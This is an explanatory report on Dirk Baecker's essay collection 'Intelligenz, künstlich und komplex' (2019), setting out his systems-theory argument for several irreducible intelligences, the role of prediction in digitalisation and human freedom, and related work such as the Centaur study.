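# Dirk Baecker's "Intelligenz, künstlich und komplex" (2019) on artificial intelligence

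## The book, its author and the theory behind it

*Intelligenz, künstlich und komplex* ("Intelligence, Artificial and Complex") is a short book of five essays by the German sociologist Dirk Baecker, published by Merve in Leipzig in 2019. Baecker asks whether machine intelligence is intelligence at all. He argues that machines have their own kind of intelligence, and that it is a mistake to picture it as a copy of human intelligence that catches up with the original and then overtakes it. He also argues that there is no single human intelligence to overtake, because organisms, brains, minds and societies each have their own, and no science can reduce one of these to another.

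The book's argument comes from systems theory, the branch of sociology that Baecker's teacher Niklas Luhmann (1927–1998) developed. Luhmann held that society consists of communications, not people, and much of what Baecker writes about machines depends on that idea.

Baecker completed both his doctorate and his habilitation, the further qualification German universities traditionally expect of a professor, under Luhmann. He held the chair of cultural theory and management at the University of Witten/Herdecke when he gave the public lecture *Digitalisation and the next society* (2019). Re:publica's 2020 conference profile, *#rp20 Speaker Dirk Baecker*, also describes him as dean of a faculty there. By April 2023, he was at Zeppelin University in Friedrichshafen, according to his own list of publications, *Schriftenverzeichnis* (2023). The list begins with a study of information and risk in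 the market economy (1988) and includes later work on banks, management, theatre and universities.

Baecker had been writing about intelligence for a quarter of a century before artificial intelligence appeared in the title of one of his books. In 1994 he gave a paper in Vienna called "The Intelligence of Ignorance in Self-Referential Systems". A year later he contributed an essay on the distribution and function of intelligence in systems to a German collection on sociology and artificial intelligence. He had also written a long paper in 1992 on the difference between communication and consciousness, the distinction on which the 2019 book relies most. He returned to the social effects of computing in *Digitalisierung* (2026).

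### The five essays

Four of the essays also appear outside the book. The first is in *(Un)ergründlich?* (2020), edited by Krenn, Hunt and Parycek, a volume from the Fraunhofer institute FOKUS in Berlin on artificial intelligence as a source of social order. There it has the longer title "Wir zählen nicht nur bis eins" ("We do not count only to one"). The second is in *Virtuelle Lebenswelten* (2020), edited by Schäfer, Tuschling and Rieger, which has a copyright date of 2021.

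| Essay | Pages in the book | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| "Künstliche Intelligenz im Kontext" (Artificial Intelligence in Context) | 16–39 | Krenn and colleagues, Fraunhofer FOKUS, 2020 |
| "Virtuelle Intelligenz: Eine begriffliche Übung" (Virtual Intelligence: A Conceptual Exercise) | 40–67 | Schäfer and colleagues, De Gruyter, 2021 |
| "Neue Wetten auf Komplexität: Games und Gamification" (New Bets on Complexity) | 68–80 | Talk at the Next Level festival, Düsseldorf, 22 November 2018 |
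| "Intuition im Kontext" (Intuition in Context) | 81–100 | *Selbstverwandlung*, Metropolis, 2022 |
| "Ein philosophischer Gedanke" (A Philosophical Thought) | 101–129 | |

Three of the other versions came out after the book, although Baecker lists the book as the reprint. The explanation is probably slow publishing: the Fraunhofer volume, for one, goes back to a Berlin symposium of October 2018. (Three cross-references in the same list date the book to 2018, but its main entry has 2019.)

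The first essay sets out the general argument. This report cites the Fraunhofer printing of that essay, which is free to read. Baecker also summarised the argument at a workshop on the book in February 2021, and TU Dresden's *Künstliche Intelligenz im Kontext* (2021) is a report on that workshop.

### System, communication and consciousness

In Luhmann's sense, a system sustains itself through its own operations and so separates itself from its environment. Anything that isn't part of those operations belongs to the environment, however close it is and however much the system needs it. In the essay that Krenn and colleagues printed, Baecker writes that a system must, at a minimum, set itself apart within an environment and reproduce itself over time.

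A system admits only a little of what could happen next, and this restriction makes an uncertain world easier to deal with. But any restriction may turn out to be useless, which gives the system a new problem. Baecker concludes that a system needs some indicator of the danger it puts itself in, and he finds this indicator in the system's boundary, which is always precarious.

An ordinary conversation illustrates Luhmann's theory. Two neighbours meet on the stairs, and one asks whether the other is coming to the party on Saturday. The other, thinking about a sore tooth, says "Probably." For Luhmann the exchange is a small social system whose operations are communications: the question, the answer and whatever remark comes next. The tooth may well be the reason for the "probably", but it stays outside the conversation until somebody mentions it. The meaning of "probably" in the conversation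 depends on the reply, which might be "I'll count you in, then" or "You never come to anything". If there is no reply, the conversation ends, while both neighbours go on thinking.

Communication is the operation that makes up society, and thoughts accompany it without being part of it. A consciousness is a separate, mental system whose operations are thoughts and perceptions. A consciousness and a conversation are each part of the other's environment.

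Many readers find this separation of minds from communication perverse, since people do the talking and usually mean something by it. Luhmann never denied that a conversation needs people with minds, but it also needs air to carry the sound, and the air is not part of the conversation. The separation also explains why a conversation can take a course that neither party intended, and why neither can find out what the other is thinking except by saying more.

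Luhmann similarly distinguished consciousness from the brain. Consciousness, he observed, deletes the information about where perception takes place. Someone who sees a face is unaware of the nerve cells that make seeing it possible. In this vocabulary, a mental system is therefore separate from both the brain and society, though it could not exist without a brain.

According to Baecker, these separate systems meet in single events. The spoken "probably" is at once a movement of the mouth, a pattern of brain activity, a thought and a contribution to a conversation. Each system connects it to a different past and a different future. The event synchronises the systems only while it lasts, and they then operate separately until the next one. Baecker follows Luhmann in describing social and mental systems as continually causing their own decay, so that they need a continuation at every moment,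 unlike a building or a rulebook, which still exists when nobody is using it.

The conversation also shows what Luhmann called double contingency. Something is contingent if it could also be otherwise. Suppose each neighbour would go to the party only if the other did. Each one's choice then depends on the other's, both are free to choose either way, and both know this. They can't solve the problem by reasoning alone, because each would have to know the other's decision before making their own. Talcott Parsons, the American sociologist from whom Luhmann took the term, thought the solution lay in shared values. Luhmann thought almost any first move would do. A hesitant "probably" gives the other neighbour something to react to, the reaction narrows what can sensibly follow, and after a few turns expectations have formed.

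Citing Luhmann's *Soziale Systeme* (1984), Baecker sums this up by saying that social systems need independent actors to build relations of dependence. A person who puts a coin in a ticket machine depends on the machine, but has no reason to wonder what it expects of its customer. Each neighbour's freedom is the problem that their talking has to solve, and without that freedom they would have nothing to talk about. Baecker told re:publica in 2020 that nothing was more urgent to him than an appropriate, "presumably paradoxical" understanding of communication, and double contingency is a good example of the kind of paradox he has in mind.

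A sociologist can include machines in this picture because systems theory developed close to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines that the mathematician Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s. Baecker points out that the basic terms of cybernetics apply to any system, living or not, that deals with complexity by organising itself. The book's main subject is what this implies for the number and kinds of intelligence. Baecker writes some of it in the form calculus, a notation for drawing distinctions that the mathematician George Spencer-Brown devised.

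### Machines that follow rules and machines that learn

Baecker distinguishes the kind of machine he has in mind from an older one. In their introduction, Krenn and colleagues describe the older approach, symbolic AI, as programming explicit instructions of the form "if this condition holds, do that; otherwise do something else". Programmers who take this approach assume that rules can both describe and solve the problem. The program cannot handle a situation for which nobody wrote a rule.

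A machine learning program searches examples for statistical patterns instead of following rules written by a programmer. In supervised learning each example comes with the right answer, such as a photograph with the label "cat", and training continues until the program also gets new photographs right. In unsupervised learning the examples have no labels, and the program has to find groupings in the data by itself. Artificial neural networks are one family of such programs. They consist of layers of simple units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. A procedure called backpropagation uses the network's errors to make small corrections to the weights in several layers at once.

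For Baecker, symbol processing and machine learning have hardly anything in common. Symbol processing, he writes, rested on the assumption that one could map logical inference onto a machine and use it to solve problems. Machine learning rests on self-correcting weightings that estimate how far one probability depends on another. He places the symbolic efforts in the 1960s and 1970s and says curtly that they were "supposedly" able to replicate logical thought. Since then, he adds, researchers have rediscovered that human thinking does not reduce to classical logic anyway.

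The idea of learning machines is decades old. In a later essay, *Im physikalischen Register* (2025), Baecker dates the social history of artificial intelligence partly from 1958, when the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt published his thoughts on the perceptron, a model of the nervous system with thresholds and adjustable weights. Learning from examples therefore competed with symbolic AI almost from the start. According to Krenn and colleagues, it lost ground partly because the processors of the time were too weak, and it came back with parallel graphics processors, masses of data and better learning methods.

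The same editors call learning programs "non-trivial machines", a term from the Austrian-American cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster. A trivial machine always gives the same output for the same input. A non-trivial machine's output also depends on an inner state, which the machine's own activity changes.

A toy version needs only two buttons, A and B, and a display that shows 1 or 2. In its first state, the machine answers A with 1 and B with 2. In its second state, it swaps the answers. Each press of A switches the state after the machine answers. If someone starts in the first state and presses A three times and then B, the display shows 1, 2, 1, 1, although pressing B first would have given 2. Nothing here is random, and anyone who knows the wiring can calculate every answer. The machine is unpredictable only to an observer who sees just the buttons and display and has to guess, which soon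 becomes hopeless with more states and buttons. The neighbour on the stairs is non-trivial in the same way, since the same question may get a different answer tomorrow, perhaps because somebody asked it today.

The label "non-trivial" probably does not fit every learning program. It fits programs that go on learning while they are in use. Others, as the editors note, finish their training first and are then used in a fixed state. Unless someone adds an element of chance, a program of this second kind with no memory of earlier inputs will always answer the same input in the same way. It is opaque, but that does not make it non-trivial in von Foerster's strict sense. Baecker words this more carefully, saying that technical systems compute and "tend" to do so non-trivially.

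### What "AI" meant in 2019

The book appeared three years before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Baecker uses "Künstliche Intelligenz" to mean statistical prediction from large data sets, and he is most interested in predictions of what people will do next. Some of the surrounding discussion is now dated. Krenn and colleagues illustrated the technology's limits with an example adapted from the sociologist Max Weber. They wrote that in many cases a machine could not easily tell whether a picture of two people exchanging rings showed a wedding or a sale of stolen goods. Current models that process both images and text routinely handle such scenes.

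Baecker's description of how learning machines come about has lasted better. Language models are also products of machine learning, and in the main phase of their training they learn to predict the next piece of a text by adjusting weights. The first essay does not cover machines that answer in whole sentences and keep a conversation going, but Baecker was already thinking about that possibility elsewhere. His previous book, *4.0 oder Die Lücke die der Rechner lässt* (2018), opens with a chapter on communication with machines, and the announcement of his April 2019 lecture, *Digitalisation and the next society*, states that machines are now taking part in communication for the first time. In the essay itself he confines his analysis to human behaviour, but expects the further development of artificial intelligence to make that restriction unnecessary.

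## Baecker's case for several intelligences

Baecker begins his case for several intelligences with a complaint about the sciences of human behaviour. In "Wir zählen nicht nur bis eins" (2020), the Fraunhofer printing of the first essay, he writes that these sciences all became strong by counting only to one. Biologists count only organisms, neuroscientists only the brain, psychologists only consciousness, sociologists only society and computer scientists only the machine. When they count to two or three, they count rival models that they would like to reduce to their own.

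Baecker grants that a science often produces its most interesting theorems at its borders, where its explanations start to depend on things outside its subject. A psychologist who studies pain, for instance, soon needs to know something about nerves and about what patients will admit to a doctor. But in Baecker's view, the psychologist uses this knowledge only to sharpen the psychological question, and nobody studies how the nerve, the feeling and the complaint are related. General theories such as mathematics, semiotics and cybernetics offer concepts that every discipline can borrow, but he finds that the disciplines mostly contribute little in return.

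Baecker thinks that only systems theory, his own school, currently insists on relating several systems to one another to explain a single event. This is a large claim. In medicine, for example, George Engel proposed a combined biological, psychological and social model of illness as early as 1977.

### Five or six systems

Baecker counts "five or six" systems in human behaviour: organism, brain, consciousness, society, technology and, with reservations, culture. Each works in its own way, and he takes most of his descriptions of them from well-known authors in the relevant field.

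Baecker, following the physiologist Walter Cannon, describes organisms as keeping their internal environment in balance by constantly removing disturbances, as a body does when it sweats in the heat. Drawing on the neuroscientist Chris Frith, he describes brains as making predictions, testing them against experience and correcting them by learning. A prediction fails, for example, when someone picks up a milk carton expecting it to be full and finds it empty. Minds imagine, which for Baecker means that they put finite experiences into an infinite number of contexts. Someone whose message goes unanswered might think of a flat battery, an insult or an accident.

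Social systems produce double contingency, the mutual dependence of free choices that the two neighbours on the stairs faced. Machines compute, and cultures, if one wants to speak of them at all, symbolise the unity of meaning in a variety of events, an idea from the philosopher Ernst Cassirer. A national anthem might be an example, since it stands for the same country at a football match and at a state funeral.

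Baecker hesitates over culture because scholars dispute whether cultural systems exist. If a culture consists of values and norms, it may just be part of society, and Parsons had already given them the function of preserving a social system's underlying patterns. Baecker leaves the matter open. At the end of the essay, he suggests that culture's status may be deliberately unclear because people have yet to decide how to judge their new situation.

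The exact number matters little to Baecker. He opens the essay by asking for a count of "at least" four, and he notes that each type divides into subsystems on closer inspection. Within these types, each organism, mind and conversation is different, and at that level he counts infinitely many intelligences. In *Digitalisierung*, he adds an intelligence of emotion, which reacts when things turn out better or worse than expected, and intelligences of organs from the heart and stomach to the fingertips. He also credits forests, cities and even winds with their own forms of intelligence. A longer list is consistent with the claim that there is more than one intelligence, but it makes it harder to say what would not count as one.

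### What makes a system intelligent

Baecker defines complexity before he defines intelligence. He calls a phenomenon complex if it depends on several systems that need one another but cannot be reduced to one another. In a Berlin talk, *Zum Umgang mit Komplexität in der Systemtheorie* (2023), he derives a simpler version from the complex numbers of mathematics. A complex number such as 3 + 4i has a real part, 3, and an imaginary part, 4, which mathematicians draw on two axes at right angles. Adding to the real part never changes the imaginary part. Similarly, Baecker calls something complex if it is a unity of at least two elements that stand "orthogonally" to each other, so that neither translates into the other.

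His best example is language, which needs both communication and consciousness, though neither determines it alone. In communication, what has been said makes some continuations more likely than others, but somebody also has to perceive the words and follow them. Baecker says that language moves back and forth between the two and therefore depends more on situation and context than people often like to admit.

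In the 2020 essay, Baecker calls a system's behaviour intelligent to the extent that the system both solves its own problem and reproduces it. Eating solves the problem of hunger, but it also keeps alive a body that will be hungry again. A good answer in a conversation settles one question and gives the other person something new to ask. A system that solved its problem for good would have no reason to continue. Baecker adds that intelligence rises with the number of possibilities a system takes into account when it selects one of them.

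Baecker takes the idea of selection from the English psychiatrist and cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. In his 1961 paper *What is an intelligent machine?*, Ashby identified intelligence with goal-seeking processes that show a high power of "appropriate selection". He treated whatever is peculiar to living brains as neither intelligent nor stupid. He argued that people and computers show their powers in the same way and face the same limit, because nothing can select better than chance without receiving and processing information.

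A combination lock illustrates this limit. A lock with four dials of ten digits has 10,000 combinations, and a thief trying them blindly needs about 5,000 attempts on average. If the lock is faulty and each dial clicks at the right digit, the thief can use that information to set the dials one at a time, in at most 40 settings. The American researchers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon saw intelligence in much the same way in their 1976 lecture on symbols and search, which Baecker cites as an example of the older, symbolic approach to AI. A problem solver faces too many possible sequences of steps to try them all, and its intelligence lies in using what it knows about the problem to skip most of them.

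For Ashby and Simon, the thief's problem ends when the lock opens. Baecker adds the requirement that a system reproduce its problem, which suits living, mental and social systems much better than machines. A route planner that has found a route does nothing more until somebody enters another destination. It is more intelligent than any driver if intelligence is measured by the number of options weighed, but it does poorly on Baecker's added test because it does not supply itself with new problems. Baecker does not explain how to combine these two tests, although he certainly counts machines among the intelligent systems. In *Digitalisierung*, he calls computers intelligent, "though differently".

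Principia Cybernetica Web's entry *Intelligence* separates the ability to draw appropriate distinctions from the ability to choose well among the things distinguished, and notes that Ashby dealt largely with the second. The thief's lock comes with its dials and digits, but in a conversation or a worried mind the alternatives have to be worked out before one can be selected. Baecker's interest in a calculus of distinctions can be read as an attempt to add an account of the first ability.

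### From intelligence to control

Baecker suggests that if intelligence means searching for the best option, cybernetics shifts the problem to something more basic, which he calls control. He describes control as an "integral" that relates a system's autonomy to the complexity of its environment. The term is a metaphor, since he gives no function to integrate. A system has control if it can still make its own choices when its environment confronts it with more than it can deal with. For example, a small theatre has control if it can keep deciding what to put on while audiences, critics and funders all want different things from it.

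Baecker then remarks that artificial systems probably still have this control problem ahead of them. He doubts whether machines are independent enough to need control of their own. This differs from the "control problem" of AI safety, which is how people can keep powerful AI systems under human direction. He supports his remark only with the phrase "much suggests" and a reference to an essay by the historian of technology George Dyson. He also does not describe what a solution would look like, so it is hard to say whether newer machines have come closer to one.

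On the human side, Baecker thinks nobody has yet formulated the control problem for organisms, brains, minds and societies taken together, because no school of research routinely studies how they are connected. Talcott Parsons came nearest in 1978 with his "paradigm of the human condition", which distinguished these levels and related them to one another. Other scholars did not take it further, partly because his scheme of four boxes seemed too rigid. Baecker turns to Spencer-Brown's form calculus for a more flexible scheme.

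### The formula for a single event

The formula describes an event X that some algorithm processes as a datum, D. Baecker writes the datum as D_x. Spencer-Brown's basic sign is a hook called a cross, which draws a distinction between an inside and an outside. Round brackets can do the same work, and the formula then grows one system at a time:

```
(organism)
((organism) brain)
(((organism) brain) society)
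((((organism) brain) society) computer)
D_x = (((((organism) brain) society) computer) consciousness) n
```

Baecker places the organism in the deepest space, inside all five brackets, to show that it sets the most restrictions, since a person can do only what a body can do. Consciousness stands inside only one bracket and has the most freedom to determine its own states. The unmarked state, n, lies outside all the brackets and stands for everything Baecker assumes in the description without naming it. The notation does not include culture.

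Each bracket relates what is inside it to what is outside it by both negation and implication. For example, a society is not a brain, but it implies brains. Both readings have a basis in Spencer-Brown's calculus. When he applies it to logic, a bracket means "not" and two terms side by side mean "or", so (a) b means "not a, or b", which is equivalent to "if a, then b".

The bracketed version omits one element, the re-entry. Baecker has the whole form re-enter itself at its innermost point, the organism, so that the outcome of one event becomes part of the conditions for the next. He compares the result to the eigenvalue of a recursive function, a value that stays the same when the function is applied to it. For example, if one starts with any number and repeatedly halves it and adds one, the results approach 2. Starting from 10, they are 6, 4, 3, 2.5, 2.25 and so on. Applying the operation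 to 2 gives 2 again. On this view, a system is likewise a pattern that persists through its own repetition.

In an example that is not Baecker's, a driver on a motorway hears a navigation app suggest the next exit and takes it. The turn is the event X, and the phone's record of it is the datum.

| System | What the turn is | What it follows from | What may come next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organism | Hands turn the wheel and the body braces itself | Two hours of sitting | The muscles relax |
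| Brain | A prediction of how tight the bend will be | Experience of other exits | A corrected estimate for the next bend |
| Society | The acceptance of a suggestion | The announcement and a passenger's doubts about it | "I told you so" |
| Computer | A new position in the data | Speeds reported by other phones | A new arrival time |
| Consciousness | The thought of being home before dark | The memory of last week's traffic jam | Relief or regret |

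All five rows describe one movement of the car. Once the turn is over, the driver's muscles relax whether or not the passenger is still complaining. The unmarked state includes whatever nobody in the car has thought about, such as who drew the map. With the re-entry, the turn also changes the starting point for everything that follows, including the next suggestion, because the driver is now on a country road and a little more tired.

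To use the notation, an analyst must name the systems involved, put them in order and leave a place for what the analysis omits. The order is a claim that others can dispute. Someone who believed that drivers no longer really choose their routes might move the computer further in, where it would set more restrictions. But the formula contains no unit for depth, and Baecker gives no rule for deciding between two orders on the evidence. He presents his own order as an example and says that every concrete case needs a new investigation. He does not calculate with the formula, although Spencer-Brown's calculus has rules for simplifying expressions (two empty brackets side by side count as one, and an empty bracket inside another cancels out). He uses the calculus to write down dependencies between independent things. He does not rule out causes, but he regards them as material the systems work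 with, not as what determines the form.

Baecker describes the space of the formula as polycontextural, a term from the German-American philosopher Gotthard Günther, who worked on the logic of cybernetics. Günther calls a domain a contexture if every statement in it is either true or false. "The driver's pulse is rising" is true or false in physiology, and "the driver agreed to the detour" is true or false in the conversation in the car. Polycontexturality means that there are several such domains and that none of them contains the rest. To say that something is *not* a rise in pulse leaves open whether it is a thought, a remark or a calculation. Baecker concludes that describing how the domains are connected requires a logic with more than two values. He does not set out such a logic, and he notes that Günther's proposal has remained unused as a research programme. For now, he describes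 this many-valued space with a calculus that begins with two states, marked and unmarked.

### From Kant's reason to a description of intelligences

The plurality of systems also changes what unifies a person. Baecker writes that learning machines injure human pride. People can no longer trust, as Descartes did, in a reason that is master of itself. At most they can trust in a critical reason like Kant's, and Baecker thinks even that is giving way to complexity as the new concept of unity.

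Kant asked what must be the case for knowledge to be possible, and called this type of question transcendental. In the 2023 talk, Baecker credits him with taking this question further than anyone before, but objects that Kant ultimately made reason responsible only to itself and subordinated the senses to it. Baecker wants to give up this ranking of human faculties. Body, mind and communication compete, support one another and conflict, and any agreement between them is temporary. Norms, values and institutions aid such agreement, but people can stop finding them convincing at any time.

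This is a little unfair to Kant. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* he insists that the senses cannot think, that the understanding cannot perceive, and that knowledge arises only when the two work together. This dependence between sources that cannot replace each other is close to Baecker's own definition of complexity. The real difference is that both of Kant's sources belong to a single knowing subject, while Baecker distributes the work among systems that no subject oversees. Some of these systems, such as conversations, are not inside a person.

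His book therefore proposes to replace Kant's transcendental procedure with an empirical description of how the different intelligences deal with one another. The 2020 essay gives some idea of where this description could start. Baecker lists illness, disturbance, delusion, anomie (the breakdown of social norms), error and decadence as mechanisms that reveal which states cannot last, and the list seems to contain one for each of his six systems. He also points to Erving Goffman's 1956 study of embarrassment. Someone blushes, the others notice and tactfully look past it, and the conversation recovers. Baecker reads Goffman as arguing that embarrassment helps to build social order as well as to repair it. The example is a good one because a blush involves the body, the mind and the conversation at once. Most of the description still has to be written, and Baecker presents his essay as a model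 for possible research programmes.

### Whether irreducibility is shown or assumed

The whole argument depends on the claim that no system reduces to another. Baecker openly introduces this as an assumption, the "assumption of the incommensurability of the systems", before he describes how each one works. He then says the descriptions "underline" that the systems' intelligences are incomparable, but they do not prove it, because two things can work in very different ways and still have a common explanation. For example, a chess program and a spreadsheet do different jobs by different rules, yet the same processor runs both, and an engineer can explain every step of each in terms of the processor's operations.

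The comparison with complex numbers does not show that the intelligences are incomparable either. The two parts of 3 + 4i are independent, but they share a scale, so we can calculate that the number lies 5 from zero. Multiplying by i even turns one part into the other, because i times i is −1. Elements can therefore be mathematically orthogonal and still comparable. Ashby's definition creates a similar difficulty, because he applied one standard, the power of appropriate selection, to both people and machines. Baecker keeps that standard when he says that intelligence rises with the number of options considered. To maintain that the intelligences are incomparable, he would have to show that an organism's options and a conversation's options cannot be counted in the same way.

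Baecker can draw a better argument from Luhmann's theory than from the list of working methods. The meaning of the neighbour's "probably" depends partly on a reply that has not yet happened when the neighbour speaks, so even a complete examination of the speaker's brain at that moment could not reveal it. This is a strong reason not to reduce a conversation to one brain. A determined reductionist would answer that one should examine both brains, the air between them and the next ten seconds. Baecker has no conclusive reply to this, but he may not need one. Even with a record of every movement in the room, a reader would still have to know what an invitation is to find one in it. This weaker form of irreducibility concerns explanation and is compatible with Baecker's acceptance of causes.

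In his later writing, Baecker ties each way of working less strictly to one system. In *Digitalisierung*, he observes that prediction is typical of people as well as machines. Brains predict, and social behaviour would be impossible if people could not constantly tell the expected from the surprising. He also concedes that machines can copy intuition, hesitation and reflection once someone formulates them precisely enough, and he reports the conjecture that all other forms of intelligence can be modelled on machines. He adds that research has not got that far and has only begun to compare the different forms. His claim that machine learning models learn in a way that matches no previously known intelligence supports the view that machines have an intelligence of their own, but it leaves open how much of the other forms they could reproduce.

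## Prediction, communication and human freedom

The Baecker essay that Krenn and colleagues printed begins with a puzzle about forecasting. A machine learning program predicts human behaviour better when it has more data. Yet each event is uncertain, and more events also mean more possible outcomes. Baecker asks why the forecast still becomes more certain, and who or what limits the possibilities.

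### Where the order in the data comes from

Baecker answers that uncertainty itself forces systems to restrict what can happen next, so the events they produce already have an order when somebody records them as data. An algorithm finds this order but does not create it. He calls the result "organised complexity", a term from the American mathematician Warren Weaver.

Statistics can explain much of this without systems theory. If 30% of a shop's customers buy a certain cheese, the best guess about any single customer is that they won't buy it, and that guess is wrong three times in ten. The share of buyers in a large group is easier to predict because individual deviations largely cancel out, even though each customer remains just as unpredictable. If the customers decide independently, the share in a group of *n* people typically differs from 30% by about the standard error, √(0.3 × 0.7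 / *n*), which is 4.6 percentage points for 100 people and 0.46 for 10,000.

This is the law of large numbers, and Baecker grants that a statistician will not find it odd. The share of heads in ten thousand throws of a weighted coin converges in the same way, although no system organises the throws. Weaver classed averages of this kind, such as those life insurers rely on, as disorganised complexity. He reserved "organised complexity", the term Baecker borrows, for problems that averages cannot solve.

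But the calculation assumes that the share stays at 30% and that customers decide independently. If the decisions of any two customers have a correlation of only 0.01, perhaps because everyone has seen the same advertisement, the standard error for 10,000 people rises from 0.46 points to 4.6, about the same as for 100 independent customers. The prediction therefore depends on whatever keeps the share steady and the decisions independent, which probably includes budgets, habits and families. Baecker's general name for this is "system", but someone still has to find out what it consists of in the case of cheese.

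More data also help a program to tell groups apart. If a quarter of the customers are parents, and 60% of them buy the cheese but only 20% of the others do, the overall share is still 30%. A program that has detected this difference can predict "yes" for parents and "no" for everyone else, which makes it wrong in 25% of cases instead of 30%. This supports Baecker's point better than the law of large numbers does, because the difference between the groups exists whether or not a program searches for it.

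### Anderson's "end of theory" and Pentland's heuristics

In 2008 Chris Anderson, then editor of *Wired* magazine, announced "the end of theory". According to Baecker, the argument is that nobody needs a theory to explain events if correlations are enough to predict them, and that a theory even gets in the way because its assumptions narrow what a researcher notices.

Baecker replies that predictive algorithms already rest on theories about how events depend on one another. His example comes from Alex Pentland, an MIT computer scientist, who says one can predict people's behaviour with some probability from their material and social surroundings, their past behaviour and their goals, including the rewards they seek and the punishments they avoid. Predicting a cheese purchase might mean knowing what the customer's friends eat, what the customer bought last week and whether guests are coming.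 Baecker finds similar ideas in older work on imitation and rivalry by Gabriel Tarde and René Girard, and in the economist Gary Becker's models of people who make the best of their social situation.

The reply is effective against Anderson's slogan, because somebody decided to record purchases and not star signs. It is weaker against a more modest version, because a program can search thousands of variables that nobody chose for a theoretical reason, and not every program uses Pentland's heuristics. Baecker welcomes correlations that no theory predicted, as a corrective. He only insists that researchers then look for a theory that explains or at least describes them, and that they not give up on understanding the world just because their predictions succeed.

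In *Digitalisierung*, Baecker writes that two pieces of data, a person's earlier behaviour and current contacts, are enough to predict about 40% of the variance in what the person does. This is less precise than it may sound. If customers' weekly spending has a standard deviation of €10, a forecast that accounts for 40% of the variance still misses by about €7.70 (€10 × √0.6).

### When a forecast changes what it predicts

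So far, nobody in the shop has heard the forecast. Baecker calls what happens when they do "digitalisation". In the 2020 essay he defines it as a recursive change in how often people behave in certain ways, which occurs when algorithms' findings about these frequencies feed back into the behaviour. "Recursive" means that each result enters the next round.

Suppose the shop puts the forecast on a sign, and each percentage point shown adds 0.4 percentage points to the 30% of customers who would buy the cheese anyway. A sign showing 30% raises the share to 42%. The program learns from the new sales and changes the sign to 42%, which raises the share to 46.8%. With further updates, both figures approach 50%, where the forecast matches the share of customers who buy. That forecast is correct only because customers read it, so no program could have derived it from sales figures collected before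 the sign went up.

Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that a pollster could, in principle, publish an election forecast that stays correct after voters react to it. People's reactions to a prediction therefore don't always make it wrong, but they do make it hard to say what the prediction is evidence of.

Google's search engine contains a loop of this kind. In *Intelligence 4.0*, a Goethe-Institut essay on searching, Baecker explains that the PageRank algorithm orders websites by the links leading to them, so that users search where others have already found something. They get answers that others found useful for whatever reason, and can only hope that those answers were useful at least partly because they were right. A page near the top of the list presumably attracts more visitors and more links.

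Baecker's definition also covers findings that go only to the people who monitor the behaviour. The shop manager might read the forecast and move the cheese to eye level without telling customers, which gives them much less opportunity to disagree than a sign would. In *Digitalisierung*, Baecker speaks of surveillance when data feed back into people's behaviour through credit scores, ratings and profiles and affect it. He adds that people often notice neither the recording nor the nudges.

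### Why predictable people can be free

Many people find it insulting to hear that their behaviour follows from their surroundings, their past and their goals. Baecker asks whether this turns a human being into a rat in a maze, and warns against answering too quickly either way. He suspects that we can understand people's freedom only if we first understand the surroundings they move in and the chances they take.

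Baecker argues that people use their experience and surroundings to gain some certainty when a situation offers too many possibilities. They can then use the same means to loosen their ties. Someone may give up an old habit because the present offers something new, or avoid friends who neither understand nor support a plan. Baecker concludes that behaviour is variable because people orient themselves by their past, surroundings and goals, and that without this variability it would make no sense to speak of freedom and dignity. He adds in a note that people connect action with both freedom and necessity because the possibility of choosing always comes with the need to choose.

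He supports this with Ashby's law of requisite variety, according to which a system needs varied responses to cope with a varied environment. Suppose a commuter faces twelve kinds of disruption, from snow to a flat tyre, and each requires a different response. With only three responses, the commuter cannot reduce the twelve disruptions to fewer than four outcomes. With twelve responses, the commuter could arrive at nine every day, so colleagues could easily predict the arrival time, although the route would be almost impossible to predict.

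Baecker argues that requisite variety makes systems less predictable individually but more predictable in large numbers. He says their autonomy makes them calculable as well as incalculable, because they now work out their behaviour from their past, environment and possible goals, and others can do the same calculation. Ashby's law supports the claim about individuals, since a person with more responses is harder to predict. The claim about large numbers also assumes that many people have similar pasts, surroundings and goals. Commuters, for example, are predictable as a crowd partly because most of them have to be at work at about the same time.

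At the Dresden workshop in 2021, TU Dresden reports, Baecker attributed the limited predictability of human behaviour to people being deeply social, and said that this did not rule out free will. This is convincing as an argument about statistics, because a rate of 30% leaves every customer able to buy the cheese or not. The argument would be harder to defend if a forecaster could nearly always predict each person's next decision, including the decision to break a habit. Baecker does not discuss such a forecaster, but his claim that the systems involved cannot be offset against one another implies that none could exist.

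The more practical threat to freedom comes from people who use predictions to arrange other people's surroundings. Baecker's later book, *Digitalisierung*, is less reassuring about this than the essay. He writes there that in the age of print it was important for lovers, voters and customers to be opaque as individuals, even if statisticians could predict them as a group. Their opacity kept families, parties and firms alert. He thinks people today want to be found, which suits those who want to identify them. They build social media profiles that have to both imitate others and be unmistakable.

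### Centaur and the limits of prediction

A large study from 2025 gives some idea of how predictable individual choices are. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in *Nature*, Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues collected data from 160 psychological experiments in which more than 60,000 people had made over 10 million choices. They wrote out each experiment in plain language, with the instructions and every choice in order, and used these transcripts to further train a version of Meta's language model Llama. They then tested how well the resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of participants whose data they had not used in training.

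Centaur predicted people's choices better than the specialised models that psychologists had built for the individual tasks in almost every case. Its average error, measured as negative log-likelihood, was 0.44, against 0.56 for the specialised models. Roughly speaking, Centaur gave the choice a person actually made a probability of 64%, and the specialised models gave it 57%. Centaur also predicted choices well when the cover stories were changed and in some tasks that were not in its training data.

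These results fit Baecker's view that single decisions remain uncertain while patterns across many people are stable. They also suggest that one program can find such patterns in memory tests, gambles and learning tasks without a separate theory for each, which is closer to Anderson's idea. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues object that Centaur does not explain how people think. In a test of short-term memory, it recalled up to 256 digits, while people usually recall about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding gave the model misleading instructions and found that its answers still often matched people's choices in the original tasks. It was therefore probably relying more on regularities in the sequence of choices than on the task.

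That criticism supports Baecker, who expects past behaviour to predict a good deal but explain little. But the study only partly tests his claims. The participants chose among a few options to reach a goal set by the experimenter. They did not see Centaur's forecasts, and the design included nothing like the sign in the shop.

### People and institutions at work with machines

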